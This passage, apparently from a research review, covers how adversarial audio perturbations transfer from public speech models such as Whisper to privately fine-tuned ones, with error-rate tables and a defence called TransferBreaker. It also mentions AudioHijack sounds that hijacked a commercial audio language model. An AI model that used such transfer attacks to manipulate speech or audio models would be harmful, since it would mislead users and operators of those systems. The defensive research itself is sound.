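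The researchers also developed a defence, TransferBreaker, which fine-tunes the private model on perturbations computed partly on the public one. It cut the average word error rate under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, while ordinary adversarial training cut it to 42.8%. The error rate on unaltered speech rose from 16.4% to 18.9%, and training took about 12 times as long as normal fine-tuning. They then measured how much each additional piece of knowledge helped an attacker. The table shows word error rates for the defended Whisper-medium.

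| What the attacker has | Polish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unaltered speech) | 12.0% | 15.1% |
| The public model | 24.2% | 21.7% |
| Also the defence method and other recordings | 44.1% | 44.7% |
| Also the private training data | 48.6% | 49.1% |
| The private model's parameters | 57.5% | 58.3% |

The fourth row closely matches the DeepSpeech 2 experiment, because the attacker's copy differs from the target only in its random seed. A different seed completely stopped a targeted attack between DeepSpeech 2 models trained from scratch, but weakened an untargeted attack by only about nine percentage points between two models derived from the same Whisper model. Part of the contrast comes from untargeted attacks being easier, and Nafez and colleagues did not test targeted ones.

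Models that were not derived from the same base model still have some protection. Hussain and colleagues found that attacks transferred little between three audio-visual models. This is weak evidence, because the attack used in most of that test fooled even the model it was built on in only 4% to 10% of cases. In a separate test of the encoders, a perturbation built on VideoLLaMA2's encoder reduced the similarity between the original and altered encodings to 0.50 in that encoder and to no less than 0.62 in the others. Attacks built on CTC models failed against Whisper, which is better evidence that a different design and training method still stop an attack.

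The reuse of encoders has therefore weakened the accidental protection considerably, but unevenly. Models derived directly from a public model have lost most of it against untargeted attacks and, on the evidence from wav2vec 2.0, much of it against targeted ones. A recogniser that a company trains from scratch on its own recordings probably keeps most of the protection, if it doesn't use the same self-supervised training method as the public models. Audio language models that share only an encoder fall in between, since AudioHijack's sounds also worked on a commercial model with a different language model in 14% to 65% of trials.
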